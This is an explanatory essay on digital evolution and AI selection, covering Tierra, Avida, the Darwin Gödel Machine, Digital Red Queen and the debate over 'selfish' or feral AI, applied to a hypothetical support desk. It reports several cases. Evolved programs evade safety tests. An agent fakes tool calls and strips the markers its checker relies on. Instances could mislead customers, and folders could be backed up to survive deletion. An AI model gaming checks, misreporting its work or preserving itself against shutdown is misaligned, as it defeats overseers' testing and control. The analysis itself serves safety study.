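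*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two ways to set up experiments with evolving programs. In the first, a researcher writes a fitness function, a formula that scores each program, and breeds from the high scorers. The support desk's weekly ranking works like this. In the second, programs compete for memory or processor time without being scored, and the ones that leave more copies become more common.

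### Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory of 60,000 instructions the ecologist Thomas Ray called the soup. He released into it one program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. Each program had its own simulated processor, and the programs took short turns running. Once the soup was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs. Older and more error-prone programs were more likely to be deleted. About one in every 1,000 to 2,500 copied instructions was changed at random. Programs could read and run their neighbours' code but not overwrite it.

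This last rule made parasites possible. The original program found its own parts by searching for short marker patterns, and one flipped bit could turn the marker for its copying routine into the marker for its end. A program with this mutation measured its own length as 45 instructions and made offspring without a copying routine. The offspring couldn't reproduce alone, but next to a full-length program they could by running its copying routine. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, which took less than an hour on Ray's laptop.

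A series of further types followed:

- Resistant hosts, 79 instructions long, kept out the 45-instruction parasites.
- A parasite of 51 instructions got round this resistance.
- Hyperparasites captured the processor of any parasite that ran their code and made it copy them instead. Ray (1996) later illustrated one using a stolen processor and its own to produce two offspring at once.
- Social programs, 61 instructions long, could reproduce only beside similar neighbours. They arose after hyperparasites had wiped out the parasites and most of the programs in the soup were close relatives.
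- Cheats of 27 instructions settled between social programs and seized control as it passed from one to the next.

Parasites also helped other programs survive. Ray switched off mutation and started a soup with 20 sizes of host. Eight sizes remained after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the test with one type of parasite added, 16 sizes, including the parasite, remained after 35 million instructions.

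Nobody ranked the programs in Tierra, so success at copying was the only criterion. Ray influenced which programs succeeded by deciding how processor time depended on their length. Giving every program equal time favoured short ones. When Ray gave longer programs an advantage, they usually stopped growing at several hundred instructions, though in one run they passed 23,000. An operator that allots computing time by a fixed rule could likewise influence which AI instances succeed without scoring them.

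Ray's longest runs, of up to 2.86 billion instructions, favoured neither short nor long programs. Program lengths stayed in the 80s for 178 million to 1.44 billion instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within one or two million instructions. The programs then kept changing in bursts separated by long quiet periods, but their lengths had not shifted to a substantially different range by the time Ray reported the results.

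Two of these communities died out soon after their programs' typical length rose from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. Ray suggests that their genomes "melted". At Tierra's copying error rate, an 80-instruction program picks up less than 0.1 errors per copy on average, so more than nine in ten of its offspring are exact copies. A 1,400-instruction program picks up between 0.6 and 1.4, so only a quarter to just over half of its offspring are exact copies. A support desk copies folders exactly, but instances that rewrite their notes every week could have the same problem. If each note has a fixed chance of getting garbled, a large folder will pick up new mistakes every week.

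### Avida

Avida, a later system, gives each program private memory and places the programs on a grid. They still copy themselves and compete for space, but a program that performs logic operations chosen by the researchers gets a faster processor and so reproduces sooner. Selection therefore depends partly on the researchers' choices and partly on success at copying.

The hardest operation, EQU, compares two binary numbers and marks the positions where they agree. A program can perform it by combining simpler operations. In 2003, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues reported in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* that populations often evolved complex operations by building on simpler ones that had evolved earlier and also earned rewards. When only EQU earned a reward, it did not evolve. No single intermediate step was essential, so different populations could evolve the same operation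 in different ways. The first programs to perform a complex operation differed from their parents by only one or two mutations.

A support desk depends less on such stepping stones. An instance can plan a five-step method and save it as one note, even if the first four steps would be useless without the fifth, so selection acts on the finished method. But a method that no instance can work out within a week still needs intermediate versions good enough to be copied.

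### Programs that behaved differently under test

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's designers, accidentally produced the best-known case of evolution getting around a safety check. According to Lehman and colleagues, he wanted to study how programs evolve to withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to stop them from also evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

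Copying speeds stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs, so the test did not reveal how fast they copied themselves elsewhere.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but speeds still rose because some programs began performing the speed-raising tasks at random, only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had a 50% chance of appearing slow in the test, and its surviving copies were faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each lineage in the main environment and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

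Ofria had set the rule for deletion, but competition for space still favoured speed. Any mutation that happened to slow a program in the test but not elsewhere let the program survive. The program did not have to understand that it was being tested.

A company that tests its best instances before copying them could run into both problems. Suppose it gives each instance 20 sample tickets and rejects any that takes a shortcut. An instance that always takes shortcuts will fail, but one that takes them on a random 5% of tickets will pass 36% of the time and then take about ten in a week of 200 conversations. Testing is therefore much less effective against occasional shortcuts than frequent ones. Ofria's final fix is harder to apply here because shortcuts in live conversations are not easy to measure, as copying speed was in the main environment.

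Some evolved programs have interfered with their scoring. In one case that Lehman and colleagues report, an evolutionary search for repairs to faulty software compared each candidate's output with the correct answers, which were stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave every candidate a perfect score. The deletion gave its own lineage no lasting advantage, but it left the search with no differences in score to select on. On a support desk, an instance that broke a shared checking tool could have the same effect.

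### Measuring whether novelty continues

Biologists and computer scientists call a system's capacity to keep producing new and meaningful forms without levelling off "open-endedness". In the 1990s, the philosopher Mark Bedau, the physicist Norman Packard and others proposed measuring it from a system's own records. Each component, such as a gene or a type of program, has a counter that rises while it stays in the population. A component that lasts a long time has probably been useful, but it may just have been lucky, so the researchers also run a "shadow" version in which births and deaths happen at the same rate but to random individuals. Counts well above those in the shadow version are a sign of adaptation.

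Three figures then describe the system: how many different components it has, how much activity they have accumulated on average, and how fast new components pass the level of activity that luck would explain. Evolution counts as unbounded if new components keep passing that level while the number of components or their average activity keeps growing. By these measures, evolution looked unbounded in the fossil record but not in the artificial systems the researchers compared with it.

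The company could use the same method on its support desk by treating each note as a component and running a small second desk where it copies instances at random. Notes that last much longer on the main desk than on the random one probably help instances get copied, whether or not they help customers.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the viewpoint of an observer who watches what a system produces and tries to predict what will come next. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting item *T* after seeing the first *t* items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

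- Novelty: for any *t* and any later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. Something harder to predict is always still to come.
- Learnability: whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. Seeing more of the past always makes a given future item easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails the first condition because, once the observer has learned the statistics of the static, nothing less predictable appears. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels fails the second because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

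Whether a system keeps producing novelty depends on who is observing it. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs, and a sufficiently advanced alien would find nothing new in them, but to a student of aerospace engineering the system is open-ended. It can also depend on how long the observer watches. AdA, an agent trained on a huge range of tasks in a simulated 3D world, kept showing new abilities for about a month before novelty began to level off, so Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended.

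The two approaches can disagree about the same desk. Bedau's method would count a thousand slightly different notes about refunds as activity if each lasted longer than chance would explain, but a manager who had read the first hundred would find little new in the rest. The observer's definition is probably more useful for an operator worried about unexpected behaviour, though its strict form requires looking infinitely far ahead. In practice, a manager could check whether someone who has read ten weeks of notes finds the notes from week 30 harder to predict than those from week 20.

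### Why most systems level off

An evolving population in a fixed world eventually finds most of what works there. AdA had 25 billion variants of its tasks, and novelty still faded because the tasks were not rich enough and the network was too small. Ray blamed the design of most earlier simulations for their limited novelty. Each individual had a fixed list of genes, each gene had a fixed list of versions, and a formula written in advance determined which individuals reproduced. Ray wrote that "such artificial selection can never be as creative as natural selection." Evolution in such a model can do little more than search through combinations the programmer has already allowed.

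Tierra had no fitness function or fixed list of genes, and it evolved a richer set of relationships between programs as a result. It still went through long periods with little change. Its programs had only each other to exploit in an otherwise simple world, so removing the fitness function doesn't seem to be enough to sustain novelty.

Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed four conditions that an evolving system must meet to be open-ended, which Hughes and colleagues summarise. The support desk meets some of them better than others:

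| Condition | On the support desk |
|---|---|
| Individuals must meet a minimal criterion to reproduce | The company copies the top 100, which is stricter than a minimal criterion |
| Evolution creates new ways of meeting the criterion | Mostly absent if customers bring the same kinds of problem every week |
| Individuals decide how to interact with the world | Present, since instances choose what to do and what to save |
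| The way individuals are represented does not limit their complexity | Largely present, though an instance can read only so many notes at once |

Letting every individual that is good enough reproduce favours variety because odd ones can reproduce too, whereas ranking favours whatever is best at the moment. A company that copied every instance that solved at least 60% of its problems would keep more kinds of instance than if it copied only the top scorers, but the instances would improve more slowly.

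Fixed tasks violate the second condition. In Tierra, the first parasites created an opening for resistant hosts, which in turn created an opening for better parasites. A method for handling refunds doesn't create new problems for other instances to solve, so as the method spreads, the desk gets closer to a point where it can't improve further.

### Selection for the ability to change

Populations may also level off because they become bad at producing useful variation. Selection can increase evolvability, a lineage's capacity to generate changes that turn out to be useful. According to the review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) forced populations of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch repeatedly between two ecological states. A lineage lasted only if its members kept producing the right mutations. One lineage evolved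 a short repeated sequence in a regulatory gene. The sequence mutated very easily and reversibly, and it worked as a genetic switch that let the bacteria adapt again and again.

The mats that Hammerschmidt and colleagues studied had evolved a similar switch. The review describes the newer experiment as the first to show in real time that selection can favour features that make a lineage more adaptable. The bacteria became better at one change that they had needed repeatedly, but this may not help them with a problem they have never faced.

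Evolvability can also increase as a side effect of selection for something else. The review describes an experiment in which researchers put a yellow fluorescent protein under strong selection, then selected for a different colour. The strong selection had produced variants that folded more reliably and so tolerated more mutations, and these variants evolved the new colour faster.

The company could select for evolvability on its support desk by judging an instance on how well its copies did several weeks later. An instance with a good habit of organising its notes might then beat one with better notes but no room for new ones. Such a habit would help instances learn harmful lessons as well as useful ones, and if they learned faster, their behaviour would also diverge sooner from what was last tested for safety.

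### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models change evolving programs more purposefully than random mutation does. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used one to evolve coding agents that edit their own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change instead.

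The system starts with one simple agent in an archive and repeats a cycle:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chances and having many offspring lowers them, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on a few coding problems, and on more if it does well.
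5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is low.

The underlying language model never changes. What the agents inherit is the code around it, including their tools and working methods.

After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Useful inventions included a tool that edited part of a file without rewriting all of it, and a routine that made several attempts and picked the best. Much of the gain carried over to other models. The search used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced it, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

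The Polyglot gain looked larger during the search, when scores on the 50 problems used for selection rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark, the gain was almost a third smaller, although the first agent scored about the same on both. Some shrinkage is normal when a search picks the best of many noisy scores, as it is when a company picks the best instances on its support desk. The agents may also have adapted to the 50 problems.

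Zhang and colleagues tested the system with each of two parts of its design removed. When the original agent made all the changes, so that agents didn't become better at improving agents, gains came early and then tapered off. When the system kept only the latest working agent, one bad change made later progress harder. In the full version, the lineage that led to the best SWE-bench agent twice included an agent that scored lower than its parent, and later recovered. A desk that copies only its top 100 instances each week could have ended that lineage at either drop.

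The archive helps with the first of Soros and Stanley's conditions, since agents qualify by being able to run and edit code. But Zhang and colleagues fixed the problems, the scoring and the rules for choosing parents in advance. Writers disagree about whether this makes the process breeding. Progress on a fixed benchmark must stop at 100%, if not earlier. One run took about two weeks, so Zhang and colleagues don't know whether a longer run would have kept improving. They suggest letting the problems evolve alongside the agents.

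### Tampering with the check

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the system a different goal, which was to stop agents from faking tool use. Agents sometimes wrote out a tool call and made-up results instead of running the tool. One agent reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any. The researchers placed special markers in the record of real tool use, so a marker in the model's ordinary text showed that it had imitated a tool call. Agents could earn up to 2 points for avoiding this and for using tools properly.

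One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it still made up tool calls. It had stopped recording the markers that the checker used to detect them, despite an instruction not to change the markers. Another lineage reached 1.67 with real improvements.

The agents tampered more often when they could see the checking code. Hiding it helped but didn't solve the problem, because the agents still controlled the records that the check relied on. Support desk instances that write their own case reports have the same kind of control. Ranking by score alone would have put the agent that removed the markers first and given it the most copies.

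### Later self-modifying agents

Later systems have changed other parts of the process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's clade is, meaning the agent and all its descendants. This measure is similar to Harris's lineage exponent, which also rates a program by its descendants. The paper also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task, so it doesn't need a separate evolutionary run.

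Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits them with gains across several domains and describes them as fully open-ended. That description seems too strong if the tasks and scores stay fixed. Better self-modification might help agents reach a benchmark's limit sooner, but it wouldn't create new tasks beyond that limit.

### Digital Red Queen

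In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) made the task change as the programs evolved. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. The paper's title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Biologists use her as a metaphor for species that must keep evolving because their rivals do.

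For comparison, Kumar and colleagues first evolved warriors against fixed opponents. In each of 294 runs, GPT-4.1 mini wrote and revised programs to beat one human-written warrior, and a simulator scored them. The evolved warriors collectively beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written ones, but the average evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9%, since most had learned to beat little besides their own target.

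In the main experiment, each round evolved a new warrior against the winners of earlier rounds. The researchers wrote the scoring rule, which rewards a warrior for surviving and outlasting others, but the earlier winners determined what a warrior had to do to score well. Across 96 runs with different starting warriors, the new warriors steadily improved against human-written opponents they had not faced before. One warrior beat or tied with about 85% of them.

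Their behaviour also became more alike from one run to another, although their code remained as varied as before. This was a surprise, and Kumar and colleagues compare it to the independent evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The trend was weak and showed up only in averages over many runs. Within each run, behaviour changed less and less, partly because of the design. In full runs, each new warrior faced all its predecessors, so each addition changed the task less than the one before. The latest warrior made up a tenth of the opposition in round ten and would make up a hundredth in round 100.

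Facing only the most recent winner would keep the task changing, but not always towards something new. Warriors sometimes formed loops in which *a* beat *b*, *b* beat *c* and *c* beat *a*. A population could go round such a loop forever, never settling down but producing nothing new after the first time round. Having warriors face ten earlier winners instead of one cut the number of loops by 77%.

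### Fixed tasks and tasks that instances change

These experiments suggest that if a support desk's customers keep bringing the same kinds of problem and the company keeps the same selection criterion, useful new notes should become rarer as the instances run out of things to learn. If the instances alter each other's tasks, each successful change can create an opportunity for another, and novelty could continue much longer.

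The first half of the prediction has better support. AdA levelled off despite its enormous range of tasks, and gains tapered off in one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Tierra offers some support for the second half, since its programs repeatedly created opportunities for one another. But Digital Red Queen shows that changing opponents can also push a population towards a single general strategy. Its older warriors never adapted, however, and Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many agents evolve at the same time in a shared environment, which would be a fairer test.

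Instances on an ordinary desk could start to alter each other's tasks. One might write a tool that the others come to rely on, creating work for instances that can repair it. Some might pass difficult customers to other instances, which might learn to pass them back. The company's instances might also negotiate refunds with customers' AI agents that learn from each encounter. Those agents would then keep changing the task even if the company never changed its ranking.

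Continued novelty wouldn't necessarily improve the desk's service to customers. Most of Tierra's famous inventions were ways for programs to exploit each other or resist exploitation. On a desk that rewards individual scores, instances could likewise keep inventing ways to avoid hard tickets and to catch others avoiding them.

A desk that has levelled off isn't necessarily safe either. Harris's result about deception concerns populations that approach the highest reachable fitness, so a desk's instances could stop changing and still mislead customers. The desk would at least be easier to study, because last month's tests would still apply to this month's instances. Even with a fixed criterion, it would probably go through bursts of change as new products and new kinds of fault appeared.

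### Control and creativity

A company that wanted its instances to keep inventing would have to give up some control over what they invented. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, trace the difficulty to gaps between three things:

- The ideal objective is what the designer wants, including that nobody gets hurt.
- The explicit incentives are what the search actually rewards.
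- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn for themselves.

Ordinary machine learning usually rewards the objective directly, such as accuracy for a system that sorts images. In open-ended search, the choice of what to reward is closer to a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. The designer sets those conditions without specifying the result, much as a regulator does with an economy. Biological evolution, for example, rewarded survival and reproduction, and intelligence was one of many results.

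Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies that want the same new technology. One lets its scientists study anything and share everything, and may also discover new weapons. The other controls all research centrally and may never find the technology. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know the best balance between freedom and control. Breeding wolves into dogs shows that people can reshape what open-ended evolution has produced, but cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without reducing the pests they were supposed to control.

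More controversially, Ecoffet and colleagues argue that a gap between explicit incentives and agent incentives can be good. Humans use birth control and pursue art and justice, none of which maximises reproduction, and much of what people value depends on that freedom. The argument is less comforting for a company running a support desk, which sets the incentives for its instances as evolution did for humans. Instances that departed from those incentives might come to value something the company's customers would hate.

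Later writers have mostly accepted that the tension exists, but they respond to it differently. *Darwin Gödel Machine* relies on containment, with isolated environments, time limits and a complete record of each agent's ancestry. Zhang and colleagues also suggest adding a part that the system can't modify and that can halt the rest of it. Their tampering case shows why that part would need its own source of evidence.

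Hughes and colleagues want people to guide open-ended systems towards discoveries that humans can understand and benefit from. They argue that safety requires putting human observers first, because a superhuman system could keep learning from its own output after people could no longer follow it. A company could watch for an early form of this on its support desk. If reading past notes no longer helps reviewers anticipate new ones, the reviewers are becoming less able to follow what the instances are doing.

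*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that constraints suited to an early stage can stop working as the system changes, so designers have to keep updating them. It also treats alignment as a different problem in open-ended systems, because their objectives can shift over time and arise from interactions between many parts. On a support desk, a rule against closing unsolved cases might work until instances began transferring those cases to each other. The company would then need a new rule after the habit had already spread.

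Ecoffet and colleagues propose, among other experiments, running a system for a while, copying its entire state, and letting the copies continue separately with different random events. This would be fairly easy with software. A company could copy a support desk after ten weeks and run the copies with simulated customers. If the copied desks developed similar habits, tests on one would provide some evidence about the others. If they developed different habits, the company would know that its live desk could have turned out quite differently, and that a good result in one trial was weak evidence about the next. Digital Red Queen found an intermediate result, in which warriors from separate runs evolved towards similar behaviour through very different code. A company whose desks followed that pattern might predict roughly what its instances would do, but inspecting one desk's notes would reveal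 little about how another desk's instances worked.

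## Whether operator-run selection is breeding or uncontrolled evolution

The company that runs the support desk designs the ranking, makes every copy and can stop at any time. People have had similar control over dogs for thousands of years, and most dogs are friendly, unlike many wild animals, which evolved without it. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, argue that AI systems currently evolve more like dogs than like wild animals. Hendrycks expects selfish AIs even with people in charge, because competition largely determines what those people select.

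### Hendrycks's case for selfish AIs

Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. The second claim rests on Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. AI agents will differ because users adapt them to different jobs. New agents will resemble old ones because developers copy, customise or imitate what already exists. Some agents will also spread more than others. Since these conditions are easy to meet, Hendrycks thinks the danger depends on how strong selection will be. Anyone who expects selection to be weak has to argue that AIs will adapt slowly, come in few kinds and face little competition.

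"Selfish" is a technical term here for any behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, with or without intent. An AI that takes over someone's job counts as selfish even if it has no concept of a person. This definition is broad enough to include ordinary automation, which makes the first claim easier to defend but less alarming.

Hendrycks expects some harmless traits to spread, such as being useful, but also others, such as merely appearing useful, gaining influence and being hard to switch off. Weak scruples can help too, because an agent that breaks the law without getting caught has more options than one that never breaks it. On the support desk, an instance might keep the only usable record of how a large customer's network is set up. Managers would hesitate to end it even if it scored poorly, while an instance that wrote clear notes for its colleagues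 would not have that protection.

Hendrycks also answers the objection that people will do the selecting. An agent that understands its situation can hide a trait that people are trying to remove. A company that does remove selfish traits may lose to a rival that keeps them, and once a business depends on an agent, it may be too late to select against that agent. More fundamentally, Hendrycks thinks companies mostly copy whatever keeps them competitive, so nearly all commercial AI development can already be described as natural selection.

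### The domestication reply

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that these conditions are minimal and that populations meeting them can behave very differently. To compare such populations, they use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which rates how Darwinian a process is along several dimensions. Most animals and plants are clear cases. Marginal ones include empires, which grow at different rates without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses, which copy themselves but don't mutate.

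The first four dimensions below come from Godfrey-Smith, and Boudry and Friederich add the other three:

| Dimension | Clearly Darwinian case | Support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional errors | Exact, with changes coming from later learning |
| Effect of small changes | Small differences in success | Probably uneven, since one line in a note can alter many answers |
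| Cause of success | The individual's own features | Features and luck, with luck causing 44% of the variance in scores in the worked example |
| Specialisation for reproduction | Some cells reproduce the body and the rest do not | None, since any working instance can be copied |
| Route of inheritance | From parents only | From the original, plus any notes that instances share |
| Source of variation | Undirected mutation | Instances choose what to save |
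| Source of selection | Blind | The company's ranking |

Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to the last row. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, so meek dogs left more offspring. Lewontin's conditions held throughout, yet the result was close to the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. An animal that escapes and chooses its own mates has gone feral, and house cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. By this test, the support desk is fully domesticated.

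Like Godfrey-Smith, Hendrycks considers the distinction between natural and artificial selection relatively unimportant. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but they think it is decisive for which traits result. They seem to be right, but then the outcome depends on what the breeders want and how well they can observe the traits they get.

Domesticated AI systems aren't necessarily safe either, as Boudry and Friederich stress. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed lethal AI systems while controlling every copy. Competition can also favour safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. But passengers hear about crashes, while a customer whom an AI instance has talked out of a refund may never learn that the company owed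 one.

Boudry and Friederich are less convincing on deception. They argue that an agent which hides its selfishness from the people selecting it must already be selfish, so selection can't be the explanation. They also see no good reason to expect deception to build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it. But designers can't select against a trait their checks don't detect, and on the support desk the weekly review spread concealment without any instance intending it, much as Ofria's test did among digital organisms.

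### The 2026 exchange in *PNAS*

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published an article in *PNAS* about "evolvable AI", AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Boudry criticised it at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and then sent the journal a shorter commentary. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in July 2026 in *Reply to Boudry*.

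The article's abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Boudry considers these equivalent to domestication and going feral, so the two sides disagree mainly about how close current AI is to the ecosystem scenario. For example, the article describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as moving towards that scenario, while Boudry replies that people still choose its benchmarks.

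### Whether breeding for intelligence erodes control

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that breeders selected for traits that didn't affect their control over the animals' reproduction. But developers will select AI for intelligence, which could help it deceive people and escape control. *Evolving AI* (2026) points out that people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves.

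Boudry responds with the example of chess programs, which developers have selected for playing strength for decades. The programs now far outplay the best humans but have not become harder to control. Boudry thinks a drive for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs are a poor comparison for support-desk instances, because a chess program wins by finding good moves, while an instance scores well partly by persuading people. But the article's argument also requires evidence that more capable instances are harder to control. That difficulty would be a correlated response to selection for skill, like the boldness that rose with skill in the earlier example. A company could check by comparing how reliably its most and least skilled instances hand over a case or stop work when told to. If there were no difference, selecting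 for skill would not by itself make instances less obedient.

### Several breeders at once

The article also objects that Boudry and Friederich assume central control over copying. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Even if a developer selects for docility, a downstream platform may select for engagement or for getting past filters.

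Boudry replies that this is still breeding, but with many breeders, just as thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops without a central plan. Breeders who want different things should be less likely to produce one selfish type. Dog breeders, for example, produced many kinds of dog. An AI that someone has selected to be addictive may do harm, as cigarettes do, but in both cases the harm comes from human aims such as profit.

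The support desk has a single operator, but thousands of customers contribute to its ranking. They may disagree about how chatty an instance should be, in which case their preferences partly cancel out. But if nearly all of them give higher marks to answers that sound certain, more customers make the selection for false confidence more reliable. Many breeders who make the same mistake can therefore produce the convergence that Boudry thinks unlikely.

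### Whether an instance gains anything by deceiving

According to the April article, deceptive behaviour in today's models already makes it hard to tell which systems are safe. Boudry regards much of this behaviour as storytelling, since a model trained on human writing will produce deceptive text when the situation calls for it. An evolutionary explanation would work only if deception were heritable and deceptive agents outcompeted honest ones over many generations. Boudry adds that developers respond to deception by retraining their models, so deception probably reduces a model's chances of spreading.

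In their reply, Müller and colleagues say that the origin of deception matters less than its effects. Whether deception evolved or came from training, it gives an AI system leverage over people. The system could use that leverage to expand its abilities, including the ability to copy itself with heritable variation, which would make uncontrolled evolution possible.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds with a stricter definition of deception from biology, in which the deceiver gains something at the expense of the deceived. A moth with false eyes on its wings counts as a deceiver without any conscious intention, because the genes for the pattern become more common when it works. Boudry says that a deployed language model has nothing similar to gain, since its future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

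That is a fair description of a frozen model that answers questions, but it is false of the support desk. An instance there can be copied more often because it misleads customers, and its copies inherit the habit if it is in the notes. This is the feedback loop that Boudry's definition requires, and the company created it by ranking its instances. This doesn't mean that instances will acquire a will to survive. Boudry thinks such drives need thousands of generations, and at one round a week, even 1,000 would take about 19 years. But a misleading habit already in one folder can spread across the desk in a few weeks.

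### Tests that look only at behaviour

Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding can go wrong because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures harder to find. Boudry accepts that this carries some risk but considers it normal. For most of history, breeders chose dogs by appearance and temperament without knowing anything about genes. Boudry and Friederich had already noted that such breeding sometimes went badly, as when potato varieties turned poisonous.

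Copying makes rare failures more serious. Suppose an instance makes a disastrous mistake in one conversation out of 10,000. It has a 98% chance of getting through a test of 200 conversations without making that mistake. If its copies then fill the desk, which handles 200,000 conversations a week, the company can expect about 20 of these mistakes a week. The company would have needed about 30,000 test conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one beforehand.

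If instances keep what they learn in text, operators can read it, which gives them an advantage over dog breeders. Pilgrim and colleagues could read the instructions that had evolved in their simulated markets. Where they had charged agents for every token, these included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". A reader could have guessed from them that accuracy was at risk. Learned weights offer a reader no such clues, so the desk's operator would lose this advantage by switching from notes to adapters.

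### Imperfect containment and precaution

The April article warns that any imperfect attempt to control an evolving population will select for ways around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) adds that an AI system might not have to wait for a lucky mutation, because it could look for the code it needed and adopt it.

Suppose 1% of instances back up their folders somewhere outside the desk, and the company misses half of these backups when it ends an instance. It also accidentally leaves one in 1,000 of the other folders undeleted. If it ends 900 instances, chosen without regard to whether they make backups, four or five folders survive because of backups and about one by accident. Over 80% of the surviving folders therefore come from the 1% of instances that make backups. If anyone later restarts an instance from a surviving folder,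 it will probably make backups too.

Boudry agrees that feral AI would be hard to eliminate for this reason, but expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been adapting to each other for decades, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The Hungarian and Belgian authors want much stricter protection. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommend absolute and complete central control over the reproduction of AI systems.

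In their rejoinder, Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Because some experts fear the collapse of human society, they want regulators to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. Several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine because of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. Boudry is more open to a narrower rule for catastrophic and irreversible harm, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild.

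The narrower rule fits the support desk better. The company can compensate a customer for a bad refund decision and restore an old checkpoint, so it can weigh most risks in the ordinary way. That approach wouldn't suit an instance that copied itself to computers the company didn't control. Müller and colleagues argue that this could happen soon, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. They acknowledge that these abilities didn't come from evolution.

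The two sides also argued over the article's question of whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID virus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in the wild, which AI lacks. The authors replied that their point was that people knew the possible routes to a pandemic and could have regulated them more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes.

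### Selection that nobody intended

Much of what could happen on the support desk falls between deliberate breeding and blind evolution. Boudry and Friederich recount how Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with "methodical selection", in which breeders deliberately pursue a trait, and then moved on to "unconscious selection", in which people favour certain animals or plants and so change the breed without planning to. Darwin used this as a step towards natural selection, where nobody chooses.

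The company's ranking is methodical selection for high marks from customers. It is also unconscious selection for anything that goes along with high marks, including influence on customers and boldness with their accounts. Automating the ranking makes unconscious selection more likely, because software compares only the marks, while a manager who reads cases before choosing might notice that the winners have something odd in common.

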